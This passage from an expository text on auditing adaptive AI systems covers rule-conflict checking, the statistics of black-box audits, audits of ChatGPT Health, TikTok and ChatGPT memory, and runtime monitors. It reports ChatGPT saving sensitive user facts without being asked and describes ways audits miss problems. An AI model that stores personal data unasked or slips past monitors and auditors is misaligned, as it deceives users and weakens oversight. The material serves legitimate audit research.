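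The first of these rules sets no deadline for a stressed patient. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, explain that a rule stops applying altogether if its exception holds and names no alternative action, so a stressed patient has a deadline only if another rule sets one. The exception presumably exists to spare people an examination they cannot face yet, but it would also excuse leaving them in the bay for three hours. An auditor would want to know how DAISY decides that a patient is stressed, since an oversensitive detector would excuse almost any delay.

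### A consent rule and a fairness rule

The table follows two values through to a pass condition for the triage system. The rules and all the numbers are invented.

| Step | Consent | Fairness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value | Autonomy | Fairness |
| Norm | Patients decide which measurements the hospital takes | The system ranks all patients on equally complete information |
| Requirement | When a patient refuses the oxygen reading, do not take it within 30 minutes, unless there is a medical emergency | When the oxygen value is missing, take the reading within 10 minutes |
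| Measurable property | The time from each refusal to that patient's next oxygen reading | The time from each missing value to that patient's next oxygen reading |
| Pass condition | No reading within 30 minutes of a refusal, except in emergencies that a clinician confirmed | A reading within 10 minutes for at least 95% of patients overall and at least 90% in every age group |

The consent criterion allows no failures. Boltz and colleagues class informed consent as hard ethics, and a hospital cannot excuse ignoring one patient's refusal by pointing to nineteen others it respected. The fairness criterion tolerates some late readings because sensors fail and nurses are busy. Its second threshold is meant to stop the delays from falling mainly on one group, and the auditor needs enough patients in each group to tell a real gap from chance. The rule itself covers one patient at a time, so only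 the pass condition compares groups.

Somebody has to choose the 95% figure, because it does not follow from the idea of fairness, and the auditor should record who chose it and why. The criteria also depend on what the system records. If the robot does not log refusals, the hospital has to add a log before an auditor can test a criterion based on the time since a refusal.

A precise deadline can reveal a fault before anyone builds the system. Calinescu and colleagues describe a home-care robot that must call for help within four minutes of a user's fall if the user agrees. One design let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. Software that checked a model of this design against the rule found a sequence of events in which the robot called too late because it was fetching ingredients for a meal.

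### Finding a conflict between rules

Each of the two triage rules is sensible on its own, but sometimes the system has to break one of them. Suppose a patient refuses the finger sensor at 9.00 in the evening. The consent rule then bars an oxygen reading until 9.30. At 9.05 the system registers that the value is missing, and the fairness rule requires a reading by 9.15.

A careful reader might notice this with only two rules, but longer sets are harder to check. Kolyakov and colleagues asked eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a doctor and two engineers, to write rules from descriptions of what a system could do. The group wrote 233 rules, and a software check found 40 problems, roughly one for every six rules.

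The software, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the rules into logic and passes them to a satisfiability checker, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together. It finds conflicts by searching for a situation the system could reach in which every possible course of events breaks at least one rule. The refusal at 9.00 followed by the missing value at 9.05 is such a situation. The tool then shows the sequence of events and highlights the clauses that conflict. It can also identify a rule as redundant if no sequence of events breaks that rule while obeying all the others.

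Calinescu and colleagues describe a similar conflict for their home-care robot. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another bars the call for four minutes after a fall unless the user agrees to it. If the alarm sounds one minute after the fall, the robot has to call by minute three, but the ban lasts until minute four. They suggest cutting the ban to one minute, which leaves the robot time to call even if the alarm sounds at the moment of the fall.

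Comparing the same rules with the robot's purpose revealed a more serious problem. The rule that protected the user's autonomy required the user's agreement before the robot could call for help, so the robot could not call for someone who lay unconscious on the floor. The revised rule bars the call only if the user is responsive and does not agree. The robot therefore needs a new ability to check whether the user is responsive, for instance by asking whether they are okay and detecting that no answer comes.

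In the triage case, a shorter ban would be a poor solution because the robot could then pressure a patient who had just refused. Instead, the hospital could add an exception to the fairness rule: if a patient has refused the reading, a nurse sees them within 10 minutes. Software can confirm that this removes the conflict. Clinicians and patients should decide whether a nurse's judgement is a fair substitute for an oxygen reading.

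Even the repaired rules would allow the robot to take a reading at 9.31 without asking again. LEGOS-SLEEC can detect this kind of gap, but only after someone has thought of the unwanted behaviour and described it.

The software can also miss a conflict because it treats the names of events as symbols without meaning. Feng and colleagues give the example of two rules for a low battery, one that mutes notifications and one that sends the user a warning. Existing tools reported no conflict, but GPT-4 suggested that the two actions contradict each other. Feng and colleagues now use a language model to propose such relations, which stakeholders review. The software detects the conflict between the triage rules only because both refer to an "oxygen reading". If the fairness rule had called for "complete vital signs" instead, the software would have reported no conflict, even though the patient's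 situation would have been the same.

### Values that differ and change

Autili and colleagues criticise the usual practice of writing these rules before a system enters service, because the people writing them do not yet know its users. They say ethical uncertainty arises because designers cannot observe everyone's expectations in advance, those expectations depend on the situation, and even a clearly stated requirement may have more than one reasonable interpretation. In the triage room, one patient may be happy to give up a place in the queue while the next is not, and the first may change their mind after an hour in pain.

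In 2023, Bennaceur, Hassett, Nuseibeh and Zisman proposed Values@Runtime, an adaptive framework for putting values into operation. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues count it among the methods that reveal conflicts by repeatedly asking people about their values and motivations and refining the answers.

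Autili and colleagues want designers to write what they call ethical meta-requirements. These specify how the system acquires, represents, updates and enforces preferences while it runs, but not what the preferences are. An auditor can therefore test how a system handles preferences without knowing them in advance. An invented criterion for the hospital might be that the system applies a patient's changed preference within one minute and never goes beyond the department's safety limits. But the system could meet this criterion even if it had misinterpreted the preference, so the auditor would also have to ask some patients what they had meant.

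Criteria based on human values can conflict with what a system is built to do. Silva Junior and colleagues study a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs. They model three kinds of goals: functional goals for the monitoring, normative goals such as consent, and adaptation goals for how the monitoring changes when the patient's consent does. Checking these goals with the LEGOS-SLEEC tool revealed a conflict. If a patient switched from full to partial monitoring while the system was tracking vital signs outdoors, the new consent required the tracking to stop, but the functional goal required it to continue.

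Two requirements experts and the system's engineer met to resolve this. The engineer objected that stopping the sensors would undermine the system's primary function. The three agreed that the system should anonymise the data and transmit them differently, and they removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking. As Silva Junior and colleagues say, this is evidence that their method supports negotiation. But no patient took part, and the agreement overrode the patient's choice, since a patient may not want even anonymous data to be collected.

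Their formal definition of consent may also contain a mistake. The stated goal is to monitor only the vital signs that the patient has authorised, but the formula applies this restriction only when the consent status is "full". Read literally, it restricts nothing once the patient has chosen partial monitoring, which is when the restriction matters most. An auditor who tested against the formula alone could pass a system that ignored the patient's choice.

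Strict rules also fit some values badly because people can be slightly stressed or understand half of an explanation. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) express SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true. That describes the patient more accurately, but a verdict still needs a cut-off, so somebody has to decide how much understanding is enough for consent. Researchers are still working out how to verify that a running system respects the values in its specification. Pfister (2025) takes up this question in *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*, the plan for a doctoral thesis.

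### What the auditor examines

SLEEC rules govern how a system responds to particular situations but, as *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out, they do not determine its overall objectives. In the invented cold-evening example, the triage system could have obeyed every rule about consent and courtesy while pursuing the goal that caused the trouble. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates the rules into a form that robots can reason with, also says that an ethical review of the entire system is essential.

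Mökander and Axente (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, distinguish audits of the reasons behind decisions, of the code and of the effects on people. They recommend combining these, and they include the surrounding organisation because they regard the software as part of a socio-technical system. In an adaptive system, the auditor needs criteria for five things:

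- The goals. The triage loop has a limit on the length of sessions, and an auditor would ask why it has no goal for the completeness of the readings.
- The range of changes that the system may make. Someone put "allow one attempt at the oxygen reading" on the list of permitted options, and a clinician may or may not have approved it.
- The monitors. The system records failed readings and the length of each session. If it does not record how long patients with missing values wait, the loop cannot respond to their delay.
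- The outcomes for people. These include waiting times, patients who got worse while they waited, and patients who gave up and went home.
- The organisation. The auditor has to find out who sets the goals, who receives the alerts, and who can switch the loop off at nine in the evening.

A system can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. Its goal might be reasonable while the options it is permitted are too risky. Or both might be acceptable as written, but nobody on the night shift reads the alerts.

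### Four abstraction errors

An auditor can reach a correct verdict on one part of a system and still mislead people about the whole. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds. They write about companies that develop the most advanced AI models, but all four could also occur at a hospital. The hospital examples here are invented.

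Portfolio blindness means examining the most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as typical. An AI company may have research models, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A hospital trust could show the auditor the triage bay in its main building while a second site runs an older version of the software that permits different options.

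With configuration drift, the model stays the same but the settings around it change. A developer might loosen a filter, connect a new tool or send some requests to a different model at certain times of day. The triage system made such a change itself on the cold evening, so a verdict from that morning would no longer have applied.

Safe parts can also form an unsafe whole, a problem Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm inside a larger program that chains many steps. In the hospital, the sensor software might correctly send a blank when a reading fails, and the ranking software might then treat that blank as normal.

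The remaining error, boundary mismatch, concerns security. A company with a well-protected public service may still protect its stored models poorly, so that a thief can take a model and run it without the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. The same error would occur in the hospital if no patient could tamper with the robot but an old password to a supplier's maintenance account still gave access to the triage rules.

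Brundage and colleagues conclude that an auditor should focus primarily on the company as a whole, including its models, systems, computing hardware and decision-making. Their examples make a good case for this. Brundage and colleagues say the errors they describe are not rare, but they do not measure how often they occur. Some members of the group work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do such assessments and would have more work if companies accepted the advice.

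For the triage system, even an audit of the whole organisation may be too narrow, because the hospital sets the goals and a supplier may maintain the software. Few auditors will have time to examine both completely, but they can at least follow another of the paper's recommendations and list the assumptions that connect what they examined to what they conclude. A finding about one bay with one set of permitted options is useful if the auditor reports it with those limits.

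### The objection that values cannot be certified

Some critics would reject any attempt to turn values into criteria, and much of their case comes from the researchers who write such rules. Autili and colleagues say that ethical preferences may have no crisp criteria for satisfaction. Townsend and colleagues consider the specification of a principle inherently incomplete, because a version that covered every circumstance would be too long for anyone to use or learn. On this view, a certificate for "fair triage" would only mean that the system had met the conditions someone had written down.

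Those conditions are likely to be the ones that are easy to count. Cabrero-Daniel, Fazelidehkordi and Ratushniak observe in *Trustworthy "blackbox" Self-Adaptive Systems* that evaluations of adaptive systems often focus on robustness, which may not capture ethical values, and that engineers lack clear metrics and criteria for those values. With consent, for example, a hospital can easily count ticked boxes and the minutes between a refusal and the next reading, but it is much harder to find out whether a frightened patient understood that they could refuse. If the verdict depends on the number of ticked boxes, managers also have a reason to raise that number without improving the conversation with the patient.

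Mökander and Axente base their reply on what they call ethics-based auditing, a structured process for assessing whether the past or present behaviour of an organisation or system is consistent with predefined principles. They accept that long-term indirect effects are hard to quantify. In their view, an audit should help people reach resolutions they can defend in public, even imperfect ones, rather than try to codify ethics. The auditor's main responsibilities are to prompt ethical discussion at points where it can still influence the system and to ensure there is enough documentation to answer later questions.

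An auditor who took this approach would report that the hospital chose a limit of 10 minutes and a threshold of 95%, whom it consulted, which alternatives it rejected, and whether the triage system met the threshold. The auditor would not certify the system as fair. A patients' group that thinks 95% is too low could use the report to dispute that specific threshold.

This convincingly answers the claim that values cannot be certified, because it no longer offers a certificate. It deals less convincingly with the tendency to measure what is easy. Minutes of meetings are also easy to count, and a hospital could have plenty of them while its queue was still dangerous. The auditor therefore needs some evidence that isn't scored, such as long interviews with patients who refused a measurement or left before a clinician saw them.

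Measuring an organisation against its own commitments also has a weakness, because an organisation that promises little can pass easily. Mökander and Axente treat ethics-based auditing as voluntary and aim it at values that go beyond legal requirements. Patients might learn almost nothing from an audit even if it is conducted honestly, so it matters who chooses the principles.

### Who should set the criteria

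Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define the metrics and criteria themselves, rather than only validate an approach the company chose. Townsend and colleagues look to stakeholders, because they think consulting stakeholders makes the resulting rules legitimate. The two proposals are compatible if they apply to different steps in turning a value into a pass condition.

Legislators and regulators have already set the requirements of hard ethics, although somebody still has to interpret them for the triage bay. For soft ethics, the norm should come from the people who live with the result, mainly patients and clinicians. Auditors have no special authority to decide how long a fair wait is, but they know what evidence can show that a system met a norm, so they should choose the measurable property and propose the pass condition.

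The hospital and its supplier have to help set the criteria because they know what the system can sense and do. Calinescu and colleagues report that people without technical training often propose requirements that no engineer can meet, while engineers overlook nuances in the requirements. But the auditee should not make the final decision. In the body-sensor case, the engineer's knowledge was indispensable, but a patient involved in the decision might have accepted a gap in the data to avoid anonymous tracking.

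Writing new criteria for every hospital would be slow and would make the results hard to compare. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shared repositories of requirements for each type of application. Mökander and Axente want policymakers to provide guidance on tensions between values and to create an independent body to oversee the audits. Either proposal would make it harder for an auditee to seek out lenient criteria.

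Townsend and colleagues expect some moral conflicts to remain however long people discuss them. Calinescu and colleagues say that disagreement about the requirements may be a reason to cancel a system still in development, and they regard cancellation in that case as a good outcome. A hospital cannot so easily cancel a triage system it already relies on. If patients' representatives want the oldest patients to wait least and clinicians want age left out, the auditor can measure the system against both criteria, publish both results and leave the choice to the people responsible for the hospital.

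## Testing an opaque system from the outside

Checking a system against a criterion, such as an oxygen reading within 10 minutes for at least 95% of patients, requires data. An auditor with black-box access can submit cases or watch those that other people submit. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, consider such access the minimum for a meaningful audit. The same training data or the same design can produce many different models, so an auditor has to test a particular system to learn how it behaves.

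Outside auditors mainly use four designs.

| Design | What goes in | What the auditor computes | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | Cases drawn at random from those the system handles | The share of failures, with a margin of error | An estimate for all the cases from which the auditor drew |
| Paired test | Two versions of each case that differ in one attribute | How often the answer changes, and in which direction | Whether the attribute affects the answer in such cases |
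| Simulated accounts | Scripted behaviour by accounts that the auditor controls | The difference in output between accounts that behave differently | How the system responds to that behaviour |
| Donated data | Records that real users obtain and hand over | The share of records or users with some property | What happened to those users |

### Random samples

Suppose an auditor draws 400 triage patients at random from those whose oxygen value was missing. (The hospital figures here and below are invented.) Of the 400, 24 (6%) waited longer than 10 minutes for a reading. This is slightly more than the 5% the criterion tolerates, but another sample would have given a slightly different figure. The 95% confidence interval, a range that contains the true rate in 95% of such samples, runs from about 4% to 9%, so the true rate could be above or below the limit.

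Whether the hospital passes depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur describe an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the data would be very unlikely were it true. If the auditor presumes that the hospital complies, 24 late readings are too few to overturn that presumption, and the hospital passes. If the auditor presumes the opposite, the hospital has to show that its rate is below 5%, and it fails on the same data. A presumption of compliance also gives the hospital a reason to share very little data, because a small sample rarely overturns the presumption.

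The auditor also chooses two error rates. The significance level, usually 5%, is the accepted risk of a false alarm about a system that complies. Power, often 80%, is the chance of detecting a real problem of a given size. To compare failure rates p₁ and p₂ in two groups, the auditor needs approximately this many cases in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and the 0.84 to 80% power. Suppose the system gives too low a rank to 20% of patients who speak the local language and 25% of those who need an interpreter. Then n is 7.85 × 0.3475 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090 patients per group. With only 100 per group, the auditor would detect this gap about 13% of the time. Detecting a smaller gap, between 20% and 22.5%, takes about 4,200 patients per group.

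Testing many criteria also requires a larger sample. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at 5% significance on a system that meets every criterion, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Lowering the significance level to 0.25% per test reduces the overall risk to about 5%, but it raises the required sample size from 1,090 patients per group to about 2,080.

If a system fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 trials, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who sees no failure in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an emergency department with 300 patients a day could still have a failure every three or four days. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure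 is 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

### Paired tests

Patients who need an interpreter may differ from other patients in age or illness, and those differences could explain a gap between the two groups. A paired test avoids this problem. The auditor writes 1,000 fictional cases and submits each one twice, once with a request for an interpreter and once without.

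Suppose the system gives a low priority to both versions of 180 cases and to neither version of 760. In 40 cases only the version requesting an interpreter gets a low priority, and in 20 only the version without the request does. Only these last 60 cases are evidence of the request's effect. If the request made no difference, they should split about evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 40 to 20 would occur only about 1.3% of the time. An auditor who ignored the pairing would instead compare 220 low priorities with 200, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

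The evidence here is the direction of the changes rather than their number, because many language models answer partly at random and can give different answers even to two identical submissions.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used this design to audit ChatGPT Health, which among other things advises people how urgently to see a clinician. OpenAI launched it on 7 January 2026, and from 9 to 11 January the researchers submitted 60 fictional cases through its ordinary web interface. They wrote 16 versions of each case, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care such as a lack of insurance, and whether the patient mentioned a misleading remark, for instance a friend saying it was nothing serious. Three doctors set the correct urgency for each case.

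The remarks had a clear effect in borderline cases. The recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with a remark and in 8 of 240 without one. However, the doctors considered 30 of the 32 shifted recommendations acceptable. It is more worrying that adding normal laboratory results to the case of one patient with suicidal thoughts removed a crisis line link that the service had displayed in all 16 versions. With the results added, none of the 16 displayed it.

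The results on race are less conclusive. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, a difference that was not significant. The data are compatible with anything from a rate 8 percentage points lower for Black patients to one 14 points higher. An unpaired test would need about 2,900 cases per group to reliably detect a gap of this size. The interval is too wide to support Ramaswamy and colleagues' claim that the service showed "resistance to sociodemographic biases".

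The audit's most prominent finding is that the service underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 52%. Those responses covered only two illnesses. The service underestimated an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and a dangerous complication of diabetes in 5 of 32. In an additional test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, it made no such error in 128 responses. Pooling all six illnesses would reduce the rate to 17%. The audit shows that the service could fail badly in an emergency, but not how often it failed people who had one. To estimate that, an auditor would need a random sample of users' questions.

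The results also apply only to one product in one week. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test of three newer general chatbots on questions about breathing problems. The chatbots underestimated the urgency of 8% to 22% of high-risk cases. The two tests used different cases, so comparing them does not show whether such systems have improved.

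### Simulated accounts

A recommender such as TikTok's, which picks the videos in each user's "For You" feed, responds to what the account has watched before, so an auditor has to compare whole account histories. Auditors usually create accounts, often called sock puppets, and have a program scroll, search and watch according to a script.

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether users can remove an unwanted topic from their feeds. They recorded the data that one account sent to TikTok while videos were being watched, then replayed these data under new accounts. This gave them several accounts with the same viewing history, whose later behaviour they could vary. If the feeds then diverged by more than chance would explain, the later behaviour was the likely cause.

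In an initial test, accounts that had watched cooking videos each scrolled through another 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that marked it "Not Interested". Kaplan and colleagues then did 15 runs with new accounts, five each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not Interested" reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs.

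Some of the accounts then started watching the topic again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when such an account got significantly more of the topic than one that kept rejecting it. This happened in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after "Not Interested". The scripted accounts responded to only one topic and rejected it more persistently than most people would, so the researchers do not claim that real users would see the same effects.

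Identifying cooking videos is fairly easy, and the language model that Kaplan and colleagues used for this agreed with human judges about 94% of the time. Harmful content is much harder to classify. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, collected 36,971 videos using accounts in France, Italy and Sweden with stated ages from 13 to 40. The best of the four language models they tried reached an agreement of 0.42 with native speakers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before they corrected for its errors, the estimated harmful share was higher in Italy than in France at every age. After the correction, the estimate for 40-year-olds in France rose to about 49%, above Italy's 38%. A confidence interval that covers only sampling error would not have accounted for these classification errors.

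### Data donated by real users

Scripted accounts cannot show what a system has stored about a person over months of use. Under the GDPR, people can request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them and pass it on to an auditor.

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, used data donated by 80 ChatGPT users to study its memory feature, which saves facts about a user for later conversations. They searched the users' messages for words such as "remember" and identified an explicit request behind only 84 of the 2,050 saved entries. ChatGPT had apparently saved the other 96% without being asked.

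Dash and colleagues compared the entries with OpenAI's statement that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information proactively unless a user asks. About 7% of the entries, or roughly 144, contained information in the GDPR's special categories, such as health. Even if these included all 84 entries that users had requested, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 unasked. This is evidence against a claim that ChatGPT never saves such information unasked, but OpenAI's statement is about training, which may have taken place and only partly worked. GPT-4o also labelled the entries, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on average, so someone would need to check the 60 entries before accusing the company.

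The main weakness of donated conversations is that the donors are not a random sample. Dash and colleagues recruited paid participants with at least 100 conversations, and nearly three quarters of them were men. Donors may also leave out their most embarrassing conversations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, started with 553 donated transcripts but could use only 145 after removing short ones and role play. It also used transcripts from a controlled study in which 110 people talked to a chatbot weekly for four weeks. These covered ordinary conversations more systematically, but the chatbot was set up for research.

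### Why adaptation undermines the calculations

The formulas for sample size and rare failures assume that cases are independent and that the system does not change while the auditor collects them. Both assumptions can be false for an adaptive system.

If earlier queries influence later answers, each new answer adds less information than an independent one would. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent answers by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of answers in each group, such as a session, and r is the correlation between answers within a group. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 trials in 100 sessions of 30, with a correlation of 0.1. These trials provide about as much information as 770 independent ones, so if none fail, the auditor can rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 260.

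In their initial cooking test, Kaplan and colleagues treated 200 videos from each of two accounts as a sample of 400. The videos were not independent, because TikTok chose those for each account partly from the same history. Even a correlation of 0.02 between videos from the same account would reduce the effective sample size to about 80, and the difference between watching and skipping would no longer be significant at the 1% level they used. The 15 later runs are better evidence because they used new accounts, although the result within each run depends on the same kind of test.

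Auditors can reduce the carry-over. Ramaswamy and colleagues opened a new conversation for each query. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube, used each simulated account only once. If a product stores memories across conversations, the auditor also has to switch that feature off or start with a new account.

But a clean account may not represent any real user. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 people paste the same questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, then sent those questions to the same models through the developers' programming interfaces, with no information about the user. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without user information and 35% of the time in people's own accounts. Simulated users reproduced only part of the variety found in real accounts. The models are now old,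 the study used just 13 prompts, and the chat products may also have differed from the bare models in ways unrelated to personalisation. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with Cen and Alur's statement that black-box results "are guaranteed to be faithful" to a system's behaviour in practice.

For a personalised system, the auditor has to sample users as well as questions, because a thousand questions from one account give a precise description of only what one user would see. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) covers about 394,000 videos from 323 experiments, and the number of experiments is a better guide to how much independent evidence there is.

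The test can also change the system. In the invented triage example, the loop acts when the average session over the last twenty patients exceeds 15 minutes. Suppose twelve real patients take 12 minutes each and an auditor sends in eight simulated patients who take 20 minutes each. The average rises to 15.2 minutes, and the loop responds by allowing only one attempt at the oxygen reading. The auditor has made triage less safe for the next real patient. The test results also come from two different settings, and the auditor could not tell from the system's answers when the setting changed.

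Looking at a TikTok feed changes it, because watching or skipping a video is a signal. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this when they checked their copied accounts by requesting the next 200 videos without reporting whether anyone had watched them. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes a similar precaution. Sometimes the disturbance passes quickly. When Saffari and Pierri's accounts searched for harmful topics, 35% to 56% of the results were harmful, but the feed returned to its earlier level of harmful content after the search.

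An auditor can at least avoid mistaking such changes for the effect of an attribute by submitting the two versions of a case close together and in random order. For a system in constant use, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes continuous monitoring that estimates the risk of a violation as conditions change. This suits adaptive software better than a single test, but it requires access for much longer.

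### Refuting, confirming and explaining

Outside testing is good at refuting claims. If a hospital says its system never ranks a patient without an oxygen reading, one verified counterexample refutes the claim. If it says the system does this for fewer than 1% of patients, or that needing an interpreter makes no difference to a patient's rank, the auditor needs a sample large enough to test the claim.

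Outside testing cannot confirm that a system never fails or that an attribute never affects its output. A statistically insignificant result may only mean that the sample was small. Cen and Alur find confusion about significance in the rules for a New York City law on hiring software, which call for bias audits with enough data to be "statistically significant". If the auditor presumes that the software is fair, and it is, more data will not make the result significant except by chance. An auditor can learn more by setting a tolerance, presuming that the system exceeds it, and testing whether the data contradict that presumption. Such a test can support the claim that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but only for cases like those in the sample and under conditions like those during the test. The auditor also has to trust that the system gave the same answers during the test as it gives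 other users.

An audit can also measure an outcome without finding its cause. In the TikTok election experiments, accounts that had watched Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than accounts that had watched Democratic ones. This could be because the algorithm favours one party, that party's videos hold people's attention longer, or there are more of them. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes a better design for separating these explanations, with 68 accounts, some of which followed a neutral topic for comparison.

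An auditor who controls an outside experiment can establish a cause. In the invented paired test, only the request for an interpreter differed, so the request lowered some patients' priority. The auditor cannot tell from the test how this happened. An expert may have written a rule that penalises incomplete answers, or a model may have learned the pattern from old records. Conversations through an interpreter may also take longer, push the average session over 15 minutes and set off the adaptation loop. The auditor would need deeper access to tell these explanations apart.

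## Evidence from inside the system

A request for an interpreter lowered some patients' priority, and each of the three possible causes would leave evidence in a different place. A rule would be in the list of rules, and a reaction by the adaptation loop would be in its log. A pattern that a model had learned would be much harder to find, because the model's weights aren't labeled with concepts such as "interpreter".

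### What each kind of access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send queries and read answers. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output and use this to search for inputs that make the system fail, whereas a black-box auditor has to guess. The auditor can also record the model's internal activity while it handles a case, or fine-tune the model (train it a little further). Fine-tuning can reveal whether a model still has an ability that it normally refuses to use.

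Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including training data, documentation and internal test results. The table shows how the different kinds of access apply to the invented interpreter problem.

| Access | What the auditor can examine | What this could settle | What would remain uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
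| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Whether the request lowers some patients' priority | The cause |
| Grey-box | The rules and the adaptation log as well | Whether a rule or a change of setting was responsible | What a learned model does with the request |
| White-box | All code, settings, stored knowledge and model weights | Whether the request changes the model's internal activity, and which other inputs have the same effect | Where the model learned the pattern |
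| Outside-the-box | Training data, documents and internal test results | Whether old records contained the pattern, and whether the supplier knew | How the present system behaves, unless the auditor also tests it |

Cen and Alur point out that white-box access often doesn't include the training data. They also note that black-box tests have the advantage of working the same way on a list of rules and on a neural network. An auditor who tests a system with pairs of patients doesn't need to know which of the two sets the priorities. Deeper access is therefore most useful when combined with outside testing. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their access and methods so that readers can interpret the results.

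### Monitoring a rule while the system runs

One use of internal data is runtime verification, which means checking a rule as events happen. For example, the repaired fairness rule for the triage system says that when a patient's oxygen value is missing, the system must take a reading within 10 minutes, or a nurse must see the patient within 10 minutes if the patient has refused the reading. A program can translate this rule into a monitor, a small piece of software that reads the system's events in order and updates its verdict after each one.

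The verdict is "satisfied" if nothing that happens later could break the rule, and "violated" if nothing later could undo the breach. Until then it is "undecided". The monitor starts a separate copy of the rule for every missing value. In a hypothetical example, patient B has refused the reading one evening, while patients A and C have not.

| Time | Event | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
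| 9.05 | The system registers missing values for A and B | Undecided | Undecided | |
| 9.10 | The system registers a missing value for C | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 9.12 | The sensor gets a reading from A | Satisfied | Undecided | Undecided |
| 9.16 | No nurse has seen B | Satisfied | Violated | Undecided |

Without the deadline, the monitor could never report a violation for B, since a nurse might still come tomorrow. A rule about all patients, such as "no reading is ever late", has the opposite problem. One late reading permanently violates it, but the monitor can't declare it satisfied while the department is still accepting patients.

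Undecided cases can determine whether the hospital passes. Suppose the monitor followed 400 patients and found 371 satisfied cases, 19 violations and 10 undecided cases, because the log broke off before those 10 deadlines. The failure rate is 4.75% if all 10 patients got their reading in time and 7.25% if none did. The criterion allows up to 5%, so a hospital that counted undecided cases as satisfied would pass even though gaps in its own log leave the result uncertain.

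A monitor also depends on the system to report events correctly. If the ranking software treats a blank oxygen value as normal, it reports no "missing value" event, so the monitor never starts a copy of the rule, and the patient can wait for hours without the monitor recording a violation.

Large learned models are also difficult to monitor because many rules about them refer to the meaning of text. Software can recognise a sensor reading reliably, but checking that a chatbot does not pressure a patient who has refused requires a judgement about every sentence. In practice, the monitor would need another model to make that judgement, and would be no more reliable than that model. Even a perfect monitor would cover only the conversations that took place, so an auditor could not use it to find out how the chatbot would have replied to somebody else.

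### Checking a model of the system at runtime

A monitor reports a breach when it occurs. Before an adaptation loop changes a setting, however, it needs to predict whether the new configuration will meet the system's requirements. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes ENTRUST, a method that makes such predictions and keeps the evidence for them.

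Before deployment, engineers build a probabilistic model of the system that lists its possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. Some of these probabilities are unknown at first, so the Monitor step of the loop collects data to estimate them while the system runs. The Analyse step then uses a program called a probabilistic model checker to calculate whether the system meets its requirements. If it doesn't, the Analyse step searches the possible configurations for one that does.

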